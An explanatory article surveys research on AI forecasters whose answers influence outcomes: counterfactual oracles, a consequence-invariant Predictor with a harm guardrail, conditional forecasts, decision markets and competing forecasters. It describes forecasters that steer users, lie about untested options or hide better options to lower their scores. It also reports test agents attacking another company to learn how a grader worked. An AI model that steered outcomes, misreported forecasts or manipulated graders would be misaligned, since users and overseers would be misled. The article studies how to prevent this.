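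The design works only if the Oracle cannot tell erased rounds from read ones. Otherwise the scoring would keep it honest on the erased rounds but would not constrain the answers people see. Someone must also be able to measure the outcome after an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. Feedback is also scarce, since at an erasure rate of 1% the AI needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

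The Oracle must also be unable to manipulate the automated grader. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it can't, but recent events suggest that developers shouldn't take this for granted. According to *AI Safety*, roughly 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems in 2026 took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated grader worked. Those agents could run code and exchange messages, though, which gave them far more ways to manipulate a grader than an Oracle that reports a single number would have.

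Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated their design with a small simulation, in which a simple neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people saw the forecast for a company, its profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6.

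The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error on those rounds fell to zero, but its error on the rounds people read did not, because publishing a forecast that would have been correct if unread raised the company's profit by 30%. For a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, the forecast that comes true when published is 10.5, which equals 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5. The result shows that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer. It doesn't show whether the design would restrain a capable system, because this network was far too simple to steer anyone.

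### Moving the erasures into the AI's model

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a causal graph with two copies of the same world. For the firm, the two copies are:

| World | Chain of causes |
|---|---|
| Lenders read the answer | answer → lenders' decision → survival |
| Nobody reads the answer | lenders' decision → survival → score |

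The firm's accounts affect survival in both copies. The score compares the answer with the outcome in the second copy, so an arrow runs directly from the answer to the score. But no chain of arrows runs from the answer through survival to the score. Ward and colleagues showed that an agent can intend an effect, or have an instrumental control incentive over it, only if such a chain exists. If the graph is accurate, the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to affect the firm's survival and can't intend to.

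Random erasure prevents users from seeing some answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this by erasing answers only in the AI's planning. The AI learns a model of the real world, then makes a second version of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would score best in the second version and displays that answer in the real world, so users see every answer. The lenders would see 0.5.

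But real users never see a blank screen, so the AI has no direct record of how they behave without an answer. In the firm's case, it needs to know that lenders without a forecast renew with probability 0.6. Randomly erasing some real answers would supply that information. Holtman suggests learning it from occasions when people asked a different question and the answer told them nothing about the current one. That could work while people consult the AI only occasionally. If lenders began asking about every firm, there would be few recent cases of them deciding without a forecast.

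### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which can't be the world of someone who has just read it. The firm's chance of survival would be 0.5 if nobody read the forecast, but publishing the forecast lowers that chance to 0.45, which is the figure the lenders now need.

The objection is sound, but its importance depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If the lenders heed the AI only half the time, publishing a forecast of 0.5 leads to an actual chance of 0.475, which is close enough for most purposes. But a reassuring forecast about a bank could be badly wrong if publishing it started a run.

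Even in the original example, the error of 0.05 is small, and accepting it removes the incentive to announce 0, which was wrong by 0.2. The self-consistent answer of 0.4 would be more accurate. But a question may have no self-consistent answer or several, while a given set of beliefs always has exactly one unread forecast.

For some questions, the reader wants to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. Holtman points out that people who ask about future dangers hope the predictions will prove false, because they intend to act on them. In the Covid example, no announced forecast can be correct. But if the policy makers do nothing when they hear no forecast, a counterfactual oracle would report that many infections are certain. That is true of a world without distancing, and gives the policy makers a good reason to impose distancing.

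Comparisons can also remain correct after publication. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best if the Oracle said nothing is still the best one after the Oracle gives it. An investor who asked which of the 26 simulated companies would make the largest profit would get the right name, although the forecast of that profit would be too low.

In all these cases, readers need to know whether the forecast accounts for its own effects. A lender would be wrong to take 0.5 as the firm's chance now that everyone has read the forecast, and a careful adviser would label the figure to prevent that mistake.

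### Why complete blindness is hard to specify

Erasure keeps people from reading an answer, but other AIs can still interfere with the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure. Suppose the lenders did so and the second Oracle announced 0.5. The firm's chance of survival would then be 0.45, so the first Oracle would score best by reporting 0.45 instead of the chance of survival in a world without forecasts.

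Hubinger and colleagues describe several less obvious ways in which a prediction can affect outcomes:

- Predictions of predictions: another AI forecasts what the first one would answer, and people act on that forecast.
- Later questions: an answer changes which questions people ask next, and how many. An AI that cared about its total score could use this to get easier questions.
- Similar models: AIs trained in similar ways tend to give similar answers. An AI might treat its own answer as settling what the others will announce, and choose it with their influence in mind.

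The first of these can restore the whole incentive to steer. Suppose a rival service accurately predicts what the adviser would report and announces the same figure to the lenders. On an erased round nobody sees the adviser's report of 0, but the rival announces 0 and the lenders withdraw. The adviser's expected loss is again 0.20 + 0.10p, which is lowest at 0, so it still has a reason to make the firm fail even though its own answer is erased.

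Hubinger and colleagues say that their list of examples is incomplete. This is a large part of the difficulty, because a designer can't train an AI to ignore all its effects without some way of saying what they are.

Another option is to ask a trained language model to predict what would happen in a world where nobody reads its answer. People seldom ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control, and base its prediction on that. A better prompt would describe people who had committed in advance to ignore the answer whenever a random number generator produced a certain result. Even then, the model might suspect that someone had tampered with the generator.

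Asking only about the past would prevent answers from causing the events they describe. But the model would still have information about its own existence, and might adjust its account of the past to ensure that someone builds it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world containing no powerful AIs. That would make it much less useful for forecasting the actual world.

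### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues took some inspiration from counterfactual designs, but their Predictor should forecast the effects of its own answers as accurately as it forecasts anything else, while nothing in its training gives it a reason to prefer one effect to another. They call such a system "disinterested".

The Predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions that favour simple explanations and updating them on a fixed body of data. The training loss is zero only when the Predictor matches those probabilities.

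The data also separate facts from claims. If an analyst writes that a firm is doomed, the recorded fact is that the analyst wrote this, and the Predictor must estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from what people write without imitating their goals.

The central rule, consequence-invariant training, is that training must not favour a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. The rule covers the loss, the way training updates the model, and the choice between saved versions.

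| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Training the Predictor to forecast what an answer would lead to | Rewarding it for answers that lead to preferred results |
| Choosing between saved versions by how well they fit the fixed data | Choosing between them by their accuracy after release |
| Recording what followed a released answer as data for a later training run | Feeding those results back into the current run |

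A later Predictor could learn from such records that low forecasts frighten lenders, but training wouldn't reward it for frightening them. The rule doesn't apply to customers, who could still leave an honest service for one that steers outcomes and has a better record.

Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical version of the rule. Roughly, if two futures were equally likely in advance, swapping them should not change how training treats a Predictor. They illustrate this with a value that moves one step up or down a number line each turn. The chance that it moves up equals the Predictor's announced forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in this range is correct, so an AI could steer the value without ever being wrong.

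A Predictor that respects the symmetry must treat up and down as mirror images. If it announces a 0.6 chance of moving up from −3, it must announce a 0.6 chance of moving down from 3. It therefore can't steer the value to 5 from both places, because it would have to favour moving up from both. It could still steer the value to 0, because that means moving up from −3 and down from 3.

The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the situation. In the firm example, swapping survival and failure changes the odds, so that swap gives no protection. Real Predictors will also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be symmetric. They acknowledge that this symmetry is difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

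### Choosing what to release

The Predictor treats each released answer as an intervention. When asked how likely the firm is to survive, it should reply 0.4 under do(answer = 0.4) and 0.2 under do(answer = 0). Training sends no signal back through the released answer, so the Predictor can learn what announcing 0 would do without learning to announce it.

Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a self-consistent answer, which for the firm is 0.4. Heitzig's objection does not apply to 0.4, because that figure describes a world in which the lenders have read it.

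If several forecasts qualify, the Scaffold must choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest. In the Covid example, the closest forecast is one half, which would still be wrong by one half, so releasing nothing would be better.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also applies a guardrail. People specify a harm, and the Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of that harm compared with withholding it. The odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their logarithm. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. If the harm is the firm's failure, the figures are:

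| Forecast released | Chance of failure | Increase in log-odds over silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 would block the forecast of 0 and allow the honest 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would block both, and the lenders would get no forecast because the honest one would hurt the firm. The guardrail favours some outcomes over others, but people choose the harm and the threshold, and others can inspect their choice. The guardrail also treats silence as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis. A flood warning would be one such case.

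### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that steered people could also understate the danger of its answers. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. The probabilities in this test come from the ideal posterior.

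Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Both factors depend on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss:

- R, which the paper writes as R_shell, is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C, written C_bad, is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

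Suppose that in each band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. After training, the dangerous share of each band is then at most C × R, which here is one in a million. The average across all the bands can't be higher, so the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is also at most one in a million.

The conclusion is reassuring only if both factors are small, and developers can't compute either one directly. R may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrong safety judgements about each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of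 −20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent, which they might well not be. A Predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless could repeat that misjudgement thousands of times. The argument also doesn't cover harms that need very few mistakes. One false forecast and one false estimate of its harm could ruin the firm, so the theorem gives little assurance about an adviser whose individual answers carry high stakes.

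The case for a small C rests on the training rule. If nothing in training rewards consequences, dangerous Predictors can become more common only if they happen to share some feature that training favours. This is plausible but unproved. Training changes a network enormously, and C has to cover every relevant difference between a trained network and a random one with the same loss. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

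The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Each released answer might add an acceptable amount of risk, but thousands together might add too much. If the posterior is safe over the whole period of use, a weaker result holds without any assumption about C. A Predictor with enough computing power to approach the posterior will eventually be safe, although it might be dangerous at some stages of training.

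### Limits and later work

The theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their standard of safety is also relative to the data, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the ideal posterior will underestimate it and the guardrail may let it through. Someone could also select the data so that honest answers lead to harm, and several Predictors might interact in ways the theorem doesn't address.

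Another gap is that a neural network may contain information that it can't express in plain language. The Predictor can support a forecast with a series of plain-language statements and a probability for each, which lets people inspect its reasoning, but not any information those statements leave out. Extracting such information is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say that their design solves only part of this problem. They argue that a hidden process would still need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, so their answer again depends on R being small.

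Their paper, dated July 2026, sets out requirements and proofs but reports no working Predictor. It gives no algorithm for separating facts from claims and leaves experiments to future work. Developers couldn't simply adapt an existing language model, because the design calls for training a Predictor from the start on data in which facts and claims are already separated. Fine-tuning a language model on such data could still show whether the approach improves safety or accuracy.

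*AI Safety* (September 2026) gives the Predictor a more limited role, as one safeguard alongside limits on what an agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring that runs separately from the agent. The article reports no tests of a trained Predictor. Heitzig accepts the division between Predictor and Scaffold but proposes a more cautious guardrail. The Predictor would give a range of estimates for the harm, and the system would use the top of that range to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision elsewhere.

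## Can the AI forecast each option and leave the choice to the user?

A forecast changes the firm's chances by changing what the lenders do. An AI adviser could therefore tell the lenders that the firm survives with probability 0.7 if they renew and 0.2 if they withdraw, without predicting which they will choose. A set of forecasts like this, one for each action the user might take, is called a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. The method stops predicting at the user's own choice, much as the legal doctrine of the intervening act can stop tracing causation at a later person's choice.

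### When a correct conditional forecast must exist

The figures 0.7 and 0.2 stay the same when the adviser announces them. A pessimistic forecast may lead lenders to withdraw, but if they renew, the firm survives with probability 0.7 whatever they read. In the causal graph, the forecast affects survival only through the lenders' decision, so holding that decision fixed removes the effect.

Suppose a forecaster knows which variables affect which, but nothing about how. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is then certain to exist if and only if the variable it conditions on blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

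- If every path is blocked, the probability of the outcome given the action is the same for every forecast. That probability is the correct forecast.
- If a path stays open, the graph is compatible with a world in which the outcome responds along that path and contradicts whatever the forecaster announces. No forecast is correct in that world.

A forecast can be correct even when an open path leaves it free to influence the outcome, as the unconditional forecast of 0.4 was. The theorem shows only that nobody can rely on such an answer without knowing more about how people react.

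A conditional forecast solves the problem in the Covid example, where no single announced forecast could be correct. The forecaster announces that many infections are certain without distancing but that few will occur with it. Policy makers choose distancing, infections stay low, and both statements are true.

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that blocking every path can be difficult in practice. Suppose the firm's suppliers also read the forecast and demand cash in advance when it looks bad. The firm's chances then depend on the forecast even after the lenders have decided. The adviser would need a forecast for each combination of the lenders' and suppliers' decisions, which makes four forecasts instead of two. With ten groups of readers and two choices each, it would need 1,024.

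Lenders' private knowledge causes a different difficulty. Lenders who renew a loan despite a bleak forecast probably know something good about the firm, so firms with renewed loans will do better than renewal alone would make them. A lender deciding whether to renew needs the probability of survival under do(renew), which the survival rate among firms with renewed loans probably overstates.

### The lie that nobody can check

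Suppose the lenders choose whichever option has the better forecast. If the adviser honestly forecasts a 0.7 chance of survival with renewal and 0.2 with withdrawal, they renew, and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it instead reports 0.1 for renewal and still reports 0.2 for withdrawal, they withdraw, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The lie lowers the adviser's expected loss and cuts the firm's chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.2.

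The motive is again that accuracy scores favour outcomes that are easy to predict, but here the false forecast is never tested. The forecast for withdrawal was correct, and nobody can score the forecast for renewal because nobody renewed. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster that could do the same by predicting a terrible jam on one road so that drivers take another whose traffic is easier to forecast.

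The adviser gains from the lie only when the better option is also harder to predict. If renewal gave the firm a 0.9 chance of survival, an honest forecast would have an expected loss of 0.09, and the adviser would have no reason to lie.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, the usual kind, can remove the problem when a user consults one forecaster and always takes the option with the forecast they like best. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they contain no information about which ones are good. No such rule can guarantee both that the user ends up with their best option and that the forecaster does best by being honest about it. Symmetry matters because, as Hudson points out, designers who use a symmetric rule don't have to write down how much they value every possible outcome.

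Boeken and colleagues' impossibility result covers users who react in other ways, and with these users even the forecast for the chosen option can be false. Suppose the lenders have a claim on the firm's buildings, and will withdraw only if told that the firm would then have at most a 0.1 chance of survival. If the adviser reports honestly, they renew and its loss is 0.21. If it reports 0.1 for withdrawal, when the true chance is 0.2, they withdraw and its loss is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The adviser therefore gets a lower loss by giving a false forecast for the option they choose.

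### Choosing at random

One remedy is for the user to choose at random, giving every option some chance of being tested. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues do this and divide the forecaster's score by the probability that the chosen option had of being picked.

Suppose the lenders follow the better forecast 99% of the time and do the opposite 1% of the time. The division cancels those probabilities, so the adviser's expected loss is simply the sum of its losses on the two options:

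| Forecasts (renew, withdraw) | Loss on renewal | Loss on withdrawal | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The adviser gains nothing by changing which option the lenders favour, and it does better by 0.36 if it reports honestly. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market of forecasters, a scoring rule can make the honest report the unique best one if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

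This requires the user to sometimes do the wrong thing on purpose. Of every 1,000 firms whose loans the lenders ought to renew, ten would lose them at random, and about five more firms would fail as a result. Making the random choice rarer spares firms, but the lenders then have to multiply the loss by more when it happens, by 100 at a probability of 1% and by a million at one in a million. Chen and colleagues show that the most the user could have to pay grows without limit as the probability shrinks. In training, an AI would need an enormous number of examples to learn anything from options that came up so rarely. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a terrible option because a random number generator picked it, and a forecaster that expects them to back out can lie about that option freely.

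Other researchers have tried to keep the incentive without the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) builds on methods that use other forecasters' reports in place of an outcome nobody can observe. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers people who report on a borrower at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. None of them knows what the lender will decide from the combined reports, so from their point of view each decision has some chance of being made, even if the lender follows a fixed rule. A single adviser whose forecast determines the decision does not have this uncertainty.

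### Paying for results, or for error alone

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020 to reward the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out for the user. If the lenders value only the firm's survival, the adviser earns 1 when the firm survives and 0 when it fails. The adviser then earns an average of 0.7 by being honest and 0.2 by scaring the lenders away.

This secures the right decision, but it doesn't ensure that the adviser reports accurate probabilities. An adviser that reports 0.9 for renewal and 0.1 for withdrawal still gets the loans renewed and earns the same 0.7 as an honest one. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small accuracy score for the chosen option. The score must be worth less than the gap in value between any two options, or the forecaster would again be rewarded for picking the predictable one. Here the gap is 0.5, so suppose the lenders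 add 0.4 × (1 − Brier loss). The adviser's expected reward is then about 1.02 for honest forecasts, 1.00 for the exaggerated ones and 0.54 for the lie that makes the lenders withdraw.

The same bonus for survival failed when the adviser gave a single forecast, because raising that forecast always raised the firm's chances. With conditional forecasts, the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating once the lenders have decided to renew.

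The weakness of this method is that it gives the adviser a stake in what happens. Someone must also specify what the user values, and Hudson notes that the method can fail if the outcome changes the user's preferences or their ability to report them. For example, an AI rewarded for customer satisfaction could increase its reward by making customers easier to satisfy.

The error-only score that Boeken and colleagues proposed for single forecasts avoids giving the AI a stake. It also works for conditional forecasts, but in the lenders' case it leaves the adviser indifferent between honesty and lying, because both get a perfect score. An honest adviser has no error on renewal, and one that drives the lenders away has no error on withdrawal. If a tenth of lenders renewed whatever they read, the results at their firms would expose the lie, and the lying adviser would receive an average penalty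 of 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. The score can favour the truth about every option only if users vary in what they do.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson gets round Othman and Sandholm's result by using more than one forecaster. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [the sum of s(pⱼ, q) over all rivals j] / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of forecasters, pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the option the user took, q is the true distribution of outcomes under that option, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If the user picks an option that is easy to predict, every forecaster becomes more accurate, so none gains an advantage over the others.

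The user judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it, then picks the option that looks best. The rows below show the lenders' case with two forecasters, A and B, where B is honest in every row except the third. Each pair gives the forecast for renewal first.

| A reports | B reports | Lenders | A's loss | B's loss | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2 | renew | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
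| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2 | renew | 0.57 | 0.21 | −0.36 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | withdraw | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.2 | withdraw | 0.65 | 0.16 | −0.49 |

In the second row, B's honest forecast gets the loans renewed, which exposes A's lie, and B wins by 0.36. The third row is unstable because either forecaster could gain 0.36 by switching to the truth about renewal.

Hudson's main theorem extends this to any number of options and two or more forecasters, provided they all know the true probabilities. Reports are in equilibrium when no forecaster can improve its score by changing only its own report. The theorem shows that there is an equilibrium in which every forecaster is honest, and that in every equilibrium the user takes the best option and every forecaster reports the truth about that option.

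The proof starts from the fact that a forecaster can always secure a score of at least zero by being honest. Since the scores sum to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If someone oversells a poor option so much that the user takes it, a rival can tell the truth about that option without changing the choice and expect a score above zero. If forecasters undersell the best option, any rival can report it truthfully, get the user to take it, and again expect more than zero. Neither situation is therefore an equilibrium.

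Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve the result. Developers are therefore unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

In the intensive care example, extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. A lone forecaster minimizes its loss by reporting 90% without the care and something higher, say 95%, with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and 90 of every 100 patients die instead of 20. The forecaster's loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported honestly. If a competing forecaster reports 20% with the care, the hospital provides it, and the competitor's loss is lower than the first forecaster's by 0.75², or about 0.56.

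Relying on the most favourable forecast can feel reckless when forecasters disagree. With two forecasters, the user can average the forecasts instead, as long as the user's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With more forecasters, averaging can leave them all reporting falsely, because none of them can change the decision alone. Suppose seven forecasters all report 0 for renewal and 0.2 for withdrawal. If one of them instead reports 1 for renewal and 0 for withdrawal, the averages become 0.14 and 0.17, so the lenders still withdraw. Hudson shows that this problem disappears if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, or if the user follows the advice of one forecaster picked at random.

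### What competition leaves unchecked

Competition guarantees a truthful forecast only for the option the user takes. As long as the lenders renew, both forecasters could report 0 for withdrawal and neither would lose by it. This doesn't harm a lender who only wants to know which option is better, but it does harm one who is deciding how much money to set aside in case other lenders pull out.

Such errors have some limit, because if the forecast for an untaken option is wrong enough, a rival can overstate how good that option is, get the user to take it, and still be less inaccurate than the original forecaster. The amount of error that can persist depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, assigning a probability of 0 to a possible outcome carries an infinite penalty, so a rival could always exploit it.

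A user with several forecasters who wants the truth about several options can choose among those options at random and, unlike a user with only one forecaster, can leave out any option too bad to risk. Hudson also describes a stricter rule: if the forecasters disagree about any options, the user must take one of those. The only equilibrium under this rule is for the forecasters to be honest about every option, but a tiny error by one forecaster could lead the user to take any option, even a disastrous one.

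### Experiments

In the simulation described earlier, Hudson compared the models that had learned to steer the user with models trained through two kinds of competition. In the first, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the second, Hudson switched off random parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

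Both kinds of competition kept the models from learning to steer. The models' accuracy across all eight actions continued to rise, as did the user's results. The differences from the models trained without competition were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for steering, which is comparable to training on historical data. Competing with slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward did, a difference that was also significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because, unlike identical forecasts, they let the more accurate forecast gain if the user takes the disputed action.

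The results held up when the user averaged the forecasts, when more than two competed, and when Hudson used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. But the simulated user chose partly at random, favoring better-looking actions while giving every action some chance. This randomness itself helps to expose lies. The results did not change much when the user never took actions that looked worse than the median. Nobody has yet shown the same effect with large models, real data and a user who always takes the best-looking option.

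### When forecasters know different things

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it can fail when one knows more than another. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in a market that pays each expert for improving on the current forecast. For example, a manager must hire one of two developers, and the market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A finishes on time and an 80% chance that developer B does. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to understate B's chance so that the manager hires A.

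Competing forecasters can face the same temptation. Suppose a rival wrongly believes that the firm has a 0.5 chance if the lenders renew and a 0.6 chance if they withdraw, perhaps because it expects new lenders to step in. A better-informed forecaster can exploit either mistake:

| Informed forecaster reports | Lenders | Its lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 (honest) | renew | (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04 |
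| 0.4, 0.2 (understates renewal) | withdraw | (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 |

The AI gains four times as much by hiding the better option, because that leads the lenders to choose the option its rival is most wrong about. To do this deliberately, it has to know where the rival is wrong. A slightly better-informed forecaster might not bother, but one far more capable than its rivals would have both the knowledge and more to gain.

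Hudson names unequal information as the main open theoretical problem, and considers it less worrying when both forecasters are versions of one model. But using versions of one model makes it harder to rely on the other assumption, that the forecasters really compete.

### When forecasters do not compete

Each forecaster scores zero if both are honest, and also if both tell the same lie. Competition therefore gives them no reason to collude, but the only thing that discourages them is the 0.36 that either could gain by betraying the other. If one company owned both services, its total score would be zero whatever they reported, and it would prefer the lie if it had also bet against the firm.

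Two copies of a model might lose the incentive to be honest even without an agreement. If each expects the other to report exactly what it reports, it will expect a score of zero for any answer. Using a frozen copy as the rival avoids this during training, because each update treats the rival's forecast as fixed. But a capable model might not keep treating that forecast as fixed after release.

Othman and Sandholm assume that the forecaster doesn't care what the user decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops that assumption and develops scoring rules that reward honesty even from experts who want a particular decision.

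Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, adds another channel of influence, the grading itself. A report should affect the user's decision but not the answer key that determines its author's pay. With the firm, the answer key is a plain fact. When a language model grades the advice, a persuasive report could sway the grader too. Della Penna shows that honesty still pays if

γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is what an adviser loses on average by lying when the grading is clean, D is its own stake in the decision, L is how much its pay can vary with the grade, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of different grades. Suppose lying costs 0.36, pay varies by at most 1, and a report can shift the grade by 0.1. Honesty then survives any outside stake below 0.16. Higher pay can outweigh an outside stake, but not a corruptible grader, because raising pay raises γ and L together. Della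 Penna treats collusion as a problem that this separation doesn't solve.

### Who writes the list of options?

All these methods take the list of options as given. If an option is too vague, the forecast can influence how the user carries it out. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, and a forecast that the meal will disappoint might lead the diner to order something cheap. Similarly, lenders who renew after a gloomy forecast might do so for three months instead of a year. The forecast would then affect the outcome again, and the firm's chance would no longer be 0.7.

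More precise options make the list longer, but the user doesn't have to compare every pair. Hudson shows that competing forecasters can first predict what would happen if the user chose from one half of the list or from the other. The user picks a half, and the process repeats on that half until one option is left, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

The problem is harder when the AI also chooses which options to list. Suppose it offers the lenders a one-month extension, with a 0.25 chance of survival, or withdrawal, with a 0.2 chance. Both forecasts are true, but the lenders choose the extension without ever considering an ordinary renewal, which was the best option. A lone forecaster scored on accuracy would score better by omitting renewal, since its expected loss would be about 0.19 instead of 0.21.

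Competition removes the forecasters' reason to shorten the list, because their expected score is zero whatever it contains. But something still has to propose the options. Hudson considers training an AI to do this using forecasts of each action's results, since only one action can be tried. If forecasters chose their forecasts to influence which action was taken, that AI would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict. With honest forecasts, it would learn to propose actions whose predicted results people like. That is better, but the AI would then be pursuing outcomes, and it could favour actions whose drawbacks the forecasts don't cover.

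Users can protect themselves by adding their own options, such as acting as though no forecast had arrived. For the firm, the forecast for that option is 0.5, which is what a counterfactual oracle would report. It gives the lenders a baseline for judging the other options.

Another is "something else", meaning the lenders reject the list and keep looking. Hudson's search method can use such an option by comparing one proposed action with all the rest. If the lenders would go on to find ordinary renewal, the honest forecast for "something else" is 0.7, and they can see that the list left something out. If they would give up and withdraw, the honest forecast is 0.2, and the one-month extension still looks like their best option.

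## What should an AI report when several answers would each come true?

Conditional forecasts need a list of actions. An adviser that has to give a single probability instead can look for a self-consistent answer, but sometimes there is more than one. The firm in the running example has only one, 0.4, while Heitzig gives an example with three.

A founder asks an AI adviser how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the adviser announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the startup will succeed with that probability. However, the 0.8 forecast is unstable. In Heitzig's numerical version, a forecast slightly below 0.8 makes the actual chance lower than the forecast, and a forecast slightly above 0.8 makes it higher. An adviser that started at 0.79 and kept revising its forecast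 to match the resulting chance would end up at 0.1, while one that started at 0.81 would end up at 0.9.

All three answers are honest in that each is correct once announced. The evidence about the product and the market is the same whichever one the adviser gives, so it can't determine which to give. Something else must determine that, and therefore whether the founder will probably succeed or probably fail.

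Rubi and Johannes point to two real prediction markets with a similar structure, one on whether a particular person would find a research partner and the other on whether a particular person would find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either could affect who gets in touch.

### Removing the influence or removing the choice

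A counterfactual oracle has only one candidate answer, because it reports what would happen if nobody gave a forecast. In Heitzig's version, it would report that the startup succeeds with probability 0.4. But once the investors read that figure, the startup's chance falls to 0.31, and an adviser that kept correcting its forecast would again end up at 0.1.

The problem of several self-consistent answers can also return when there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for people reading the other's. The two oracles are in equilibrium only when both give the same self-consistent answer, and there may be more than one such answer.

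Heitzig would let the AI's answers keep influencing events but remove its choice between self-consistent answers. He worries that a capable system could learn to skew whatever rule it uses to pick an answer, for example towards worlds that are easier to predict. An adviser can have a large effect on events even when only one answer is self-consistent and it has no choice to make. It can also have a choice that matters little to the founder, for example if the only self-consistent answers were 0.48 and 0.52.

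### Leaving the choice to training

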